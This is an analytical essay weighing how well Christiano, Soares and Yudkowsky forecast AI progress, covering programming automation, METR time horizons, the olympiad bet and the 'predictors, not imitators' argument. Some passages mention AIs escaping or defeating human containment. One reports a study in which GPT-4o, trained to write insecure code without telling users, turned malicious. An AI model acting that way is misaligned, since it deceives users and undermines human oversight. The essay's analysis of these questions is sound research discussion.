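Christiano also thought that Soares couldn't treat the progress of language models as neutral evidence. If Soares believes that powerful AI will make plans whose consequences it can't explain, then the fact that today's AIs mostly don't is evidence against his view, by the rule that Turner applied to hashed predictions. It is only weak evidence if Soares was already confident that weaker AIs wouldn't make such plans yet. Christiano allowed that Soares might cite AlphaZero, which plays moves it can't explain, and asked whether Soares would then predict that such a system would be hard to train to explain itself.

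Soares preferred to hear such questions before a new model came out, when he could still say which abilities would impress him. He named some, such as finding the fix for a large body of faulty code when the fix depends on some subtle behaviour of the whole system. He doubted that an AI could do this before it was close to doing the core work of programming. He wasn't sure how far language models could go, but he didn't think they would reach fully automated programming. GitHub's Copilot, which used a language model to suggest code as a programmer typed, was then the best-known AI programming tool. Soares said he would be surprised if such tools improved smoothly until they could program something as complex as Twitter with no human help.

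That is a real forecast, and it partly answers Christiano, because such tools might reach that point without the world ending. Soares admitted he was losing "a few Bayes points each day" in the meantime, because Christiano expected each next small step, while for all Soares knew, "today is the day that language models hit their wall". Soares didn't think the ratios were very large.

### How small losses add up

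Each ratio can be small while their product is large. Neither man gave numbers, so take some invented ones. Suppose that ten steps lead from the Copilot of 2022 to automated programming, and that Christiano gives each step a 90 percent chance once the one before it has succeeded, while Soares gives it 70 percent. A single success favours Christiano by a factor of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, which hardly anybody would notice. Ten in a row favour him by

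$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.7}\right)^{10}=\frac{0.35}{0.028}\approx12.$$

The 12 comes from the fraction in the middle. At these rates, Christiano gives the whole run a 35 percent chance and Soares gives it about 3 percent, so the daily losses add up to the same large loss as a single forecast of the whole run. Soares would have done well if progress had stopped, because a failure at any step would have favoured him by a factor of 3 (0.3/0.1), enough to cancel more than four successes.

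The phrase "each day" can also be taken literally. If Soares gave language models a 0.1 percent chance of hitting their wall on any given day, and a rival was sure there was no wall, each day without one would favor the rival only slightly. But after 1,600 such days (roughly the time since the exchange), the rival would be ahead by a factor of $1/0.999^{1600}$, or about 5.

### What AI could program by 2026

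METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also done. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. METR puts the horizon of GPT-3.5, from March 2022, at about 36 seconds. By November 2026 public models had reached as much as 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. If one ignores the change of tasks, that is

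$$\log_2\frac{27\times3600}{36}\approx11.4$$

doublings, so ten steps was not a bad picture of what lay ahead.

On METR's revised estimates, GPT-4 could do tasks of about four minutes in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was still at about four minutes a year later. Someone who expected progress to stall could reasonably have thought that it had. Then developers began training models to reason through problems with checkable answers. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and Kinniment and colleagues' more recent figure is about 3.6 months.

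The trend is more reliable than the horizon lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, redid the analysis to account for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 27-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours, which is still far longer than 36 seconds.

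Engineers have also finished projects on roughly the scale Soares had in mind. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved all of Bun, a tool of about 535,000 lines that runs JavaScript programs, to Rust in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs Copilot's agent, the descendant of Soares's own example, as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. According to Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), the engineer who did most of the work put the AI bill at about $120,000 and thought the project would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

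But rewriting a program is easier than building a new Twitter, because the old program already defines what the new one should do, and engineers can run both and compare the results. Both projects also had a person in charge. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that benchmarks make the models look far more independent than they are at work. He compared METR-style estimates with OpenAI's and Google's own data on how their staff use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times the horizon in Google's.

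Models also have weak judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Building something like Twitter involves many decisions about what is worth building.

Soares has not strictly been proven wrong, because language models do not yet program complex projects without human help. But they have come most of the way from what Copilot could do to building something like Twitter, and the Bun rewrite should have surprised anyone who shared his doubts in 2022. His more specific doubt about faulty code looks worse, since getting half a million translated lines to work requires finding many errors that depend on how distant parts of a program interact.

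Soares's defenders could point to the added reinforcement learning, as Yudkowsky's defenders can on the question of the giant GPT. This defense has some merit, since there was little progress in the year after GPT-4. But Soares spoke of "things like copilot" and set no condition on how developers would train them. If a language model stopped counting as one whenever its training improved, no result could be evidence against his forecast.

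### Whether the ability comes only with danger

Soares has another defense. He argued from the beginning that some tasks were so complex that only an AI smart enough to be dangerous could do them. If programming is one of those tasks, the rewrites of 2026 could mean that dangerous AI is close, and his warning about the order of events would still hold even though he misjudged what language models could do.

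An AI that programs well can help to build its successor, so the link between programming and danger is at least plausible, and some recent evidence fits it. METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and found that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3. METR thought that AI had probably caused much of the gain but had no decisive evidence for it, according to EconoTimes in *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, wrote in his summary of the study, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026), that a naive extrapolation put fully self-improving AI less than a year away.

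Soares expected automated programming to need a deep, general grasp of consequences. The models' uneven abilities count against this. They can do more than a day's programming, but they design poor experiments and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This looks more like a collection of separate skills than one deep ability that arrives all at once.

Testing the idea requires a definition of "dangerous", because a much weaker AI can already do damage. Here it means that an AI could permanently escape human control if it tried. Soares's view would gain support if the first AIs to build and run something like Twitter unaided could also, within a few months, do AI research without people or defeat serious attempts to contain them. It would lose support if such AIs wrote most of the world's software for years and still could do neither.

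Christiano also hoped that many AIs of modest ability could split a hard problem between them without becoming dangerous as a group. Soares doubted it, though he said in 2022 that there was little evidence either way. If a team of models could build a service like Twitter but couldn't escape control even by working together, that would count against Soares's view too.

This defence is hard to test in time, because evidence against it takes years to collect and evidence for it would arrive in the middle of an emergency. Christiano's objection therefore still applies to this part of the argument, though not to the plain forecast about programming.

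### The terms of the olympiad bet

In 2021 Christiano offered to bet Yudkowsky on any question about AI, science or technology, and suggested translation, coding, self-driving cars and investment, among others. Yudkowsky said this was difficult because both of them would forecast the next few years by extending the same straight trend lines. He expected business as usual until the world abruptly began to end, while Christiano expected smooth growth leading to a smooth end. Christiano answered that if they agreed about those years, Yudkowsky shouldn't later cite them as support for his view.

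Yudkowsky did list some events he thought likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and somebody spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano did not expect many such programmers either, and thought nobody would spend that much on one model until after the dangerous period. They finally found a disagreement about the mathematics olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Contestants get six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day, and each problem is worth 7 points.

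Christiano (2022) set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The bet was on whether an AI built before the contest would win gold, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had given this a probability of at least 16 percent, and Christiano gave it 8 percent. Christiano also gave a 4 percent probability to an AI solving the hardest problem, chosen by a fixed rule that usually picked problem 6. He invited Yudkowsky to go higher than 16 percent, since a bolder forecast would earn more if it came true. He later said he would treat Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16 percent.

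Christiano at first thought a gold medal by 2025 was out of reach, but he raised his estimate a lot within a week, after looking at old problems and at how many points a medal takes. He later blamed his initial guess partly on people's habit of overrating the difficulty of tasks in their own field.

He measured the stakes in bits, which are likelihood ratios on a logarithmic scale:

$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08}=1,\qquad \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84}\approx0.13.$$

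Yudkowsky would gain one bit if an AI won gold, and Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if none did. The amounts differ so much because both men expected that no AI would win gold, so an onlooker would have learned very little if none had.

### The result

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five problems of that year's mathematics olympiad and failed the sixth. Both models scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. The olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's answers, according to Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). A year earlier, a more specialized Google system had scored 28 points but had taken longer than the students' time limit.

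The mathematician Terence Tao warned against taking such announcements at face value. He pointed out that a team of students would score much higher if its leader could give them extra days, hint at good approaches, or submit only the best of six attempts. Google had given its model some general hints and a collection of good solutions to other problems. Christiano had foreseen several of these worries in the detailed rules he posted on the prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Under these rules, an AI could try many proofs but had to choose one itself, and a company could not run a hundred systems and report whichever did best. He would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible. The market settled on "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

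Mowshowitz thought the details made the outcome less clear-cut, because much of Christiano's doubt had been about the hardest problem, which neither model solved. Christiano's 4 percent forecast on that question therefore scored well. But Yudkowsky had never given a probability for it, so a likelihood ratio between the two can't be calculated.

### How much the bet shows

Someone who had trusted the two men equally on this question should afterwards favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. Other people did better than either. One commenter under Christiano's post guessed 30 percent in advance, based only on an intuition that the task would be easier than most people thought, and beat Yudkowsky by almost as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano. A play-money market opened soon after the post and was quickly trading at 40 percent, although it behaved oddly in its first days. Another commenter believed that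 most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16 percent. Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy, because he would have liked Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual view.

Even the factor of 2 may be too large if it is meant to compare the two men's general judgment. Christiano first wrote that a win should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own. A reader objected that neither had spent much effort on the question and proposed an adjustment of about 5 percent. Christiano largely agreed and moved the remark to a footnote. He described the bet as mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in.

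Luck also played a part. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. Problem 3 was unusually easy that year, and more than 15 percent of the students solved it. If it had been slightly harder, both companies might have missed the medal and Christiano might have won the bet, even though AI's abilities would have been the same. But AI's later success in research mathematics suggests that such a miss would only have delayed the medal, so the verdict on pace still looks sound.

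Christiano had also said in advance how he would change his mind about larger questions. If an AI won gold, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to 40, and of a sudden takeoff from 30 percent to 50. In odds, these are

$$\frac{0.40/0.60}{0.25/0.75}=2,\qquad \frac{0.50/0.50}{0.30/0.70}\approx2.3.$$

He was therefore willing to count the medal as roughly two-to-one evidence for Yudkowsky's side on each of them. That ratio seems about right for timing but too favorable to Yudkowsky on takeoff, because Google's score had risen from 28 to 35 in a year, which is fast but not a sudden jump from no ability.

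Yudkowsky deserves credit for forecasting the pace, but not the method. Christiano believed that the two of them were optimistic about similar ways of proving theorems by machine. He had expected that if a machine won gold, it would be something closer to a traditional theorem prover, in a year with convenient problems. Google's silver-standard system of 2024 was a fairly good match for that. The systems of 2025 were language models that wrote proofs in ordinary prose, and OpenAI said that its model was not built for the olympiad. Soares had doubted that this kind of system would ever automate programming, so the result that supports Yudkowsky's forecast also counts somewhat against Soares.

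Both MIRI writers were less sure than Christiano about what the next few years would bring. A less certain forecaster does better when something surprising happens and slightly worse whenever a trend continues. Yudkowsky gave an early gold medal a higher probability than Christiano did, and his forecast scored better by a factor of 2. Soares thought language models were more likely to stall, which has counted against him since 2022. Yudkowsky has also underestimated AI progress at least once, as Bensinger showed while defending him in 2022 by quoting his admission that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's gains.

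## The argument that predicting text requires reasoning

The language models that reached olympiad gold in 2025 solved problems that most of the people whose writing they learned from could not have solved. Many people used to think this was impossible, because they expected a machine trained to reproduce human text to end up no smarter than the humans who wrote it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, published less than a month after GPT-4 came out, Yudkowsky (2023) explained why training on human text doesn't impose that limit. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum had heard the same mistake from skilled engineers at Google, who changed their minds when given one of Yudkowsky's examples.

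### The examples

Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and guessing the next word of every text on the internet. He then asks whether this job could take more ability than the smartest person who wrote any of it had. His examples are texts that are harder to predict than to write.

Text can be harder to predict than to write. A web page somewhere probably lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Another might list hashes, the scrambled strings that Turner wanted forecasters to publish, each followed by the text that produced it. These lists are easy to make, but guessing the rest of a line from its beginning means doing the calculation backwards, which is much harder. The results section of a scientific paper is difficult to predict for a different reason. The researchers only had to report what happened in the laboratory, while a model has to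 infer it. Yudkowsky cited Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who described text as the shadow of whatever caused it. People may also spend days polishing a text, while GPT-4 had to guess each token in a fixed number of steps, which Yudkowsky put at about 200.

People make mistakes, too, and training rewards a model for predicting those mistakes. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows somebody well enough to predict their mistakes. She makes the same mistakes when she plays that person on stage, but she wouldn't necessarily make them herself. In his most extreme example, somebody told to make up random words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". A mind that could give "mongo" a 20 percent chance after hearing the first three words, and perhaps reading everything the speaker ever posted, would have to be far smarter than the speaker, who could have said anything.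 Yudkowsky did not claim that GPTs had reached that level.

Yudkowsky called it "naked mathematical truth" that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being a human. Because the task is also different from being a human, he thought it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do. He and Soares repeated a version of the argument in their 2025 book.

Readers have concluded from the essay that predicting text has no ceiling at the human level, that models trained to do it will therefore surpass people, and that such models will not think like people. The essay's examples prove only the first of these, and most of the dispute has been about the other two.

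### What the training rewards

The formula for the training penalty shows why there is no ceiling. Let $p(x)$ be the true probability that token $x$ comes next, given everything before it, and let $q(x)$ be the probability the model gives it. The model's average penalty, or loss, is

$$L=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{1}{q(x)}=\underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{1}{p(x)}}_{\text{entropy}}+\underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\text{divergence}}.$$

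*Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) gives the same formula for whole passages. The entropy is the uncertainty that remains even for a predictor that makes perfect use of the preceding text, so no model's loss can go below it. The divergence is the extra loss a model incurs because its probabilities are wrong, and it reaches zero only when they match the true ones. Neither term depends on how clever the text's author was. As long as the text contains a pattern that the model isn't using, the model can lower its loss by learning it, whether or not any human could.

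Suppose a line in the list of primes reads "8633, 89, 97". The writer picked two primes and multiplied them once. A reader who sees only "8633" and tries the two-digit primes in order, starting from 11, won't reach 89 until the twentieth division. A predictor that can't factor, but knows that a two-digit prime comes next, has 21 candidates. If it treats them as equally likely, its penalty is $\log_2 21$, or about 4.4 bits. A predictor that knows the factors has only to guess which of the two the writer put first, which costs 1 bit if the order is random and nothing if the smaller always comes first. With random order, the entropy is 1 bit and the divergence of the predictor that can't factor is

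$$\log_2 21-1\approx3.4\text{ bits}.$$

Training therefore rewards factoring by 3.4 bits a line, although the writer never factored anything.

The order of the numbers matters a great deal. If the writer had put the primes first, the predictor would have needed only to multiply. For a predictor with unlimited computing power the total penalty is the same in both cases. With two different primes it is

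$$\log_2 21+\log_2 20+0=\log_2 210+1+0\approx8.7\text{ bits},$$

where the left side has the primes first and the right side has the product first. A predictor that multiplies well and factors badly does worse when the product comes first. Papadopoulos and his co-authors used the difficulty of factoring to explain a puzzle about ordinary language. They trained identical networks to read text forwards and backwards, and the forward ones did slightly better in all eight languages they tried. In French the losses were 2.788 and 2.862, a gap of 2.65 percent, and in English the gap was 0.76 percent. In theory there should have been no gap at all.

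People often write the outcome before the events that led to it, as Tom Shlomi pointed out under Yudkowsky's essay, so ordinary text also contains problems that are harder to predict than to write. The difficulty comes from having to continue a problem that someone else has set, which is also what users ask of a chatbot. Yudkowsky's title suggests instead that it comes from predicting as opposed to imitating. He contrasted GPTs with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and another tries to detect them. If the first network starts from a blank page, it can choose its own primes and multiply them. Christiano replied that if it has to complete a text that somebody else began, its task is even harder than a GPT's. To continue "8633" convincingly, it would need the factors too.

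### Why a hard task may not produce a clever model

Christiano agreed that GPTs could become much smarter than humans in the limit, but he thought the difficulty of perfect prediction was little evidence about models that were nowhere near it. He imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which is in some sense much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. A player that ignores the encrypted message still wins a third of the time. If training produces that player, the difficulty of perfect play is no evidence of its abilities.

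For a model to surpass people at something, its network has to be able to do the necessary calculation, and training has to find it. The text must also contain enough examples to make the calculation worth learning. Take an invented case in which a million lines like "8633, 89, 97" are scattered through ten trillion tokens. Learning to factor would lower the average loss by

$$\frac{3.4\times10^{6}}{10^{13}}=3.4\times10^{-7}\text{ bits per token},$$

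and the network could probably spend its capacity better elsewhere.

A network could also memorize the answers, since there are only 210 products of two different two-digit primes. *The Scaling Hypothesis* suggests that a network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition. The general method is better only when there are too many sums to memorize. If the primes are very large, the network can't memorize their products, but it probably can't factor them either. Gwern expected the most useful training to come from problems between these extremes, which are similar enough for a general method to help but not similar enough for a table of answers to work.

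The hash example is the least realistic of all. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, which they call epiplexity, from what looks like noise to that learner. Good cryptography produces strings that no efficient program can tell from random ones. A predictor with unlimited computing power could work out the text behind a hash, so the example proves that there is no limit to the ability that predicting text can reward. But a real network would learn almost nothing from even a long list of hashes.

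The same paper also describes a case that supports Yudkowsky's argument. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules, and stable shapes appear that travel across the grid and collide. A predictor with unlimited computing power would just apply the rules. A predictor with too little computing power for that would do better by learning the types of shape and how they behave, although the shapes aren't part of the rules. A limited predictor can therefore learn more than anybody put into the process that made its data. Finzi and colleagues warn that their measure doesn't show whether this knowledge will be useful for any other particular task.

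### Kulveit's objection

The longest reply to the essay came from Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher. He agreed that predicting text can require more than human ability, but said that Yudkowsky's later steps were "confused or wrong". He argued that human brains also learn by predicting what the senses will report, and that this task can require more than human ability too. As an example, he cited a friend who had worked on the data that revealed the Higgs boson, which meant predicting the combined results of a vast number of particle collisions. In his view, people and GPTs differ in what they predict, how they are built and how much computing they can use, and none of these differences follows from one task being "harder" than the other.

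Kulveit argued that one cannot compare the difficulty of a task with the difficulty of "being a human" without specifying how well each must be done. GPT-4 fell short of people at what people do, but it predicted text better than any person could. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that being a human is not enough to do a GPT's task, and that he was responding to people who thought imitation could never lead beyond human ability.

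That reply is correct, but it defends less than the essay claimed. In a later review under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader called this a motte-and-bailey, in which an author makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The reader also asked why the difficulty of GPTs' task should affect how they think, when surely what counts is whether the task is different. Another reviewer thought the post was popular because its author was famous and its conclusion was correct, but that its reasoning was invalid. A defender answered that Kulveit had misread the post, and that Yudkowsky was describing how training keeps pushing a model to improve after it reaches human ability.

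I think the defender is right about the ceiling and Kulveit about the rest. Someone could accept every example in the essay and still expect text predictors to stall well below human ability, or expect them to think much as people do.

### Actress or simulator

Yudkowsky ended by denying that GPTs are simulators, which most readers took as a reply to Janus. Janus's 2022 essay *Simulators* had compared a language model to the laws of physics, which determine how any situation develops but are not themselves any of the people or objects in it. Likewise, the model determines how a text continues, and the text can contain characters with aims and opinions. On this view, it is a mistake to attribute a character's aims to the model.

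Janus replied to Yudkowsky that a predictor becomes a simulator as soon as someone uses it to write text token by token. Another commenter suggested separate names, "static GPT" for the network that gives the probabilities and "dynamic GPT" for the process that generates text. This settles the dispute over words, since "predictor" describes the network and "simulator" describes the process. The remaining question is whether there is anything like an actress behind the characters, with thoughts that differ from theirs.

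Yudkowsky thought so because identifying a speaker precisely is harder than being one. A person can predict how a flint axe will chip without becoming like the axe. Christiano agreed that a GPT probably doesn't first work out whom to simulate and then simulate them. But he asked whether its most useful thinking happens *in order to* predict people or *via* predicting them. A user can ask a model how a news story will turn out, or ask it to predict what a person reasoning about the story step by step would say. If the second method gives better answers, the model has copied useful steps from people, and those steps help the model for the same reason they help people. Christiano expected the second method to be the most useful way to apply models to most valuable work until they came much closer to the limit.

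Kulveit made a similar point about mistakes. Suppose a child who forgets to carry adds 47 and 38 and writes 75. The simplest way to predict this is to add the numbers without carrying. Random slips can't be predicted this way, but a predictor with limited capacity would devote little of it to them. For many ordinary mistakes, then, the predictor has to reproduce part of the writer's reasoning. It needs the correct answer as well only when the child might remember to carry.

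In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), Kelsey Piper pointed out that next-token prediction is only one stage of a language model's training. Scott Alexander went further in his response, Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). He argued that people who call AI "just" a next-token predictor confuse the process that shaped a mind with what the mind does. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but nobody solving an equation is thinking about reproduction. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brains that evolution gave humans also learn largely by predicting their senses. Someone who meets a tiger predicts what will happen next by knowing about tigers, and Alexander thinks a language model predicts text by knowing about the world in much the same way.

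Alexander's example of what happens inside a model came from Anthropic, whose researchers studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude has to track how many characters it has used and compare that count with the length of the line. It represents the count as a position on a twisted curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares the two by rotating one such curve against another. No human consciously does anything like this, but he found research suggesting that brain cells that track a person's location use doughnut-shaped patterns about as strange.

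If he is right, Yudkowsky's claim that GPTs won't think like humans is true of the low-level machinery but has little bearing on the reasoning built on top of it. Two lines of work from 2025 support a middle position. Anthropic researchers found directions in the internal activity of small open models that matched character traits such as flattery and malice, and they could bring out a trait by strengthening its direction. Another group trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling users, and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, as though it had inferred what sort of character would write such code. Models evidently contain something like human characters, and training can switch between them. This fits Janus's picture well, but it doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's, because an actress could also have a repertoire of characters.

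### People against models

Before Yudkowsky wrote his essay, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had tested whether being human is enough for a GPT's task, in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. They paid 60 people to guess each next token in passages from the web before seeing it. Out of 18,530 guesses, people got 29 percent right and GPT-3 got 56 percent. A model with 125 million parameters, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size, beat every participant. Practice made little difference. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26 and 32 percent.

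Part of the gap arose because the models divide text into awkward fragments, and it narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. A model's training rewards good probabilities, not just a correct first choice, so they also ran a second experiment. They showed 54 people two possible next tokens, one real and one produced by a small GPT-2, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. People again did worse than small models. This result is less reliable, because some participants found the scoring confusing and people are generally bad at giving precise probabilities.

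The experiments support Yudkowsky's statement that being human is not enough, but they also show that little follows from it. GPT-2 was already better than people at predicting text and still wrote worse than they did. Shlegeris and colleagues explained that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones and know a vast number of facts. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay gave the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". People care whether the model knows that "Kenya" comes next, but the training penalty counts "rainy" just as much. A model can therefore predict thousands of unimportant words better than people do and still do worse on the few that need thought.

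*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model can beat people at this game and still plan badly. During training, the text before each guess is always real, but when the model writes, most of that text is its own. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that mistakes would therefore build up. If each token has a probability $\varepsilon$ of containing an error that the model never repairs, the probability of $n$ good tokens in a row is

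$$(1-\varepsilon)^n,\qquad\text{for example}\qquad0.999^{5000}\approx0.7\%.$$

A commenter who agreed with LeCun described how ChatGPT, while analysing a chess game, wrongly wrote that a queen had been captured and then continued as if it had. That was a fair description of the models of 2023. But LeCun's formula assumes that models never correct their errors, and the agents of 2026 could not finish a day's programming without correcting theirs.

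Anthropic also found planning inside a model in 2025. Its researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote a rhyming couplet and found that it represented the word "rabbit" internally as a possible rhyme before it began the second line. When they suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Training to predict one token at a time had produced planning at least a line ahead, presumably because knowing where a line will end helps to predict its beginning. This is better evidence for the essay's main idea than the primes or the hashes, because it shows a real network learning something that the loss rewards only indirectly.

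### Chess players who surpassed their teachers

In the forum discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, a commenter called titotal imagined an advanced GPT trained on every human chess game but no computer games. titotal wrote that it might become brilliant at modelling Magnus Carlsen, but it would learn to play human chess, and a program built to win, such as Stockfish, would crush it. Shlomi answered that one could train it on records that name the winner before the moves, then ask it to continue a game whose record names White as the winner. titotal thought this would still be pattern matching on human games.

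A year later, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues ran a small version of the experiment in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained 50-million-parameter networks on records of human chess games from Lichess, using only games by players below a certain rating. The networks predicted the record one character at a time and never saw a board or the rules. Those trained on players rated up to 1000 and those trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

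They did it by averaging out mistakes. Suppose that $k$ players contributed equally to the data, and let $R(f_i)$ be the average quality of player $i$'s moves. A network $\hat f$ that copies the mixture exactly has quality

$$R(\hat f)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\le\max_i R(f_i),$$

so it can't beat the best player. But a program can also choose moves at a low "temperature", which means favouring whatever the network considers most likely. Imagine a position in which the players find the best move 40 percent of the time, and otherwise go wrong in so many ways that no bad move gets more than 15 percent. Exact copying finds the best move 40 percent of the time, while always taking the most likely move finds it every time. The low temperature in effect lets the players vote. The network's play improved mainly in a small number of positions, where an individual player might have blundered.

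Voting has limits, since a network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggested that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes extra random errors, but that such errors don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. They found less variety in the moves of the stronger groups, which fits this explanation. They also wrote that their result was not evidence of new abstract reasoning.

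Both sides of the forum argument were partly right. A model trained only to predict can outplay everyone it learned from, so imitation can exceed its source in practice as well as in theory. But these networks gained a few hundred rating points by removing noise, which is very different from the superhuman inference in Yudkowsky's examples. Even the weakest setting of Stockfish in the study was rated about 1550.

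### How much came from reinforcement learning

AI has since surpassed nearly everyone at mathematical research, but its developers used reinforcement learning as well as text prediction to get there. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning had raised a model's success rate on a difficult American mathematics contest for school students from 15.6 percent to 71 percent. The model had previously only learned to predict text. Similarly, METR's time horizons hardly moved in the year after GPT-4, then grew quickly once developers trained models to reason through checkable problems.

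Reinforcement learning accounts for more than three quarters of the final score on that contest, but that share doesn't measure how much it contributed to the model's ability to reason. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, and an untrained network producing random tokens would never solve a contest problem, so there would be no successes to strengthen. By predicting what people wrote, the model learned mathematical vocabulary, common methods and the habit of working in steps. This is close to what Christiano meant by being smart via predicting humans. Reinforcement learning then taught the model to use those steps much better than it did after prediction training alone.

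The expectation that models would surpass people has therefore come true in mathematics, but largely through a kind of training the essay doesn't discuss. A LessWrong reviewer had already written in 2024 that the limits of a model trained only to predict human text were an "academic" question, because developers were adding so many other methods. Nobody has needed to test the essay's weakest premise, which was that training on prediction alone would make a network that capable.

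### Whether the essay was foresight

Yudkowsky published the essay after GPT-4 had already gone further than he expected, so it can't count as a forecast of GPT-4. Gwern had already made much of the same argument in 2020, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He wrote that as a model masters spelling and grammar, more and more of its remaining errors are ones that only understanding can remove. It may write that ice cream melts in a freezer, or describe somebody as alive and then, ten sentences later, as dead. A model would have to understand such passages to predict them perfectly.

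Gwern was also more open about the gap between the ideal predictor and a real one. He admitted that the argument had never convinced him before GPT-3, because it felt "too much like a magic trick". Computer scientists know of several methods that would produce intelligence on a computer bigger than the universe, and text prediction might have been another. He also assumed that a model which predicted text as well as people do would have to understand everything they understand. Experiments by Shlegeris and colleagues make this look doubtful, because by their measurements GPT-2 was already better than people at prediction in 2019.

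Seven months before Yudkowsky's essay, Janus had also written in *Simulators* that a perfect predictor would be more formidable than anyone it learned from. Kulveit linked to another earlier post that argued for the same conclusion, in his opinion more soundly. Yudkowsky's 2023 essay mainly added vivid examples, which seem to have persuaded people.

Yudkowsky had the central idea much earlier, though. In MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, from 2018, he criticized a plan to build a trustworthy AI out of many systems that each imitate a person. He liked the thought behind it, because an exact copy of a good person would also be good, but he thought it obvious that "exact imitation is a bigger ask than superior capability". It would be harder, he argued, to build a program whose games a scholar couldn't tell from those of Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Go master,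 than one that could beat him. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could pass for human under the strictest questioning would probably have to be smarter than any human alive.

This is the main point of the 2023 essay, and Yudkowsky made it two years before GPT-3. He was right and deserves credit for it. But he used it to argue that exact imitation would be too demanding to rely on. Someone who accepted his reasoning in 2018 would have expected developers to reach superior ability by some other route first, and to imitate humans well only later. Instead, inexact imitation proved practical, and developers got broad abilities from it long before any model could pass the strict test he had in mind. Nothing in the 2018 text suggests that he expected so much from imperfect imitation.

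## Whether MIRI changed its account of why human values are hard to specify

A model that predicts human writing well has to learn a great deal about what people want, because people write about it so much. In October 2023 Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that this should make MIRI's writers more hopeful. He wrote that they had warned for years that human values would be very hard to specify, and that GPT-4 had made the job look much easier. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger each replied that he had misunderstood them, and Barnett thought they were rebutting an argument he hadn't made. If MIRI's writers replaced a failed reason for expecting disaster with a new one and didn't admit it, readers should trust the new reason less.

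### What Barnett claimed

Barnett agreed that MIRI's writers had always expected an advanced AI to understand people, and had always seen making it care as a further difficulty. He rejected the accusation, which many people had already made, that MIRI expected AI to be too stupid to understand human values. His complaint was about value specification, which means obtaining a function that people can use to rank outcomes as humans would.

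Call the value that people place on an outcome $V(x)$. Specifying it means getting hold of a function $\hat V$ that a computer can run, with

$$\hat V(x)\approx V(x)$$

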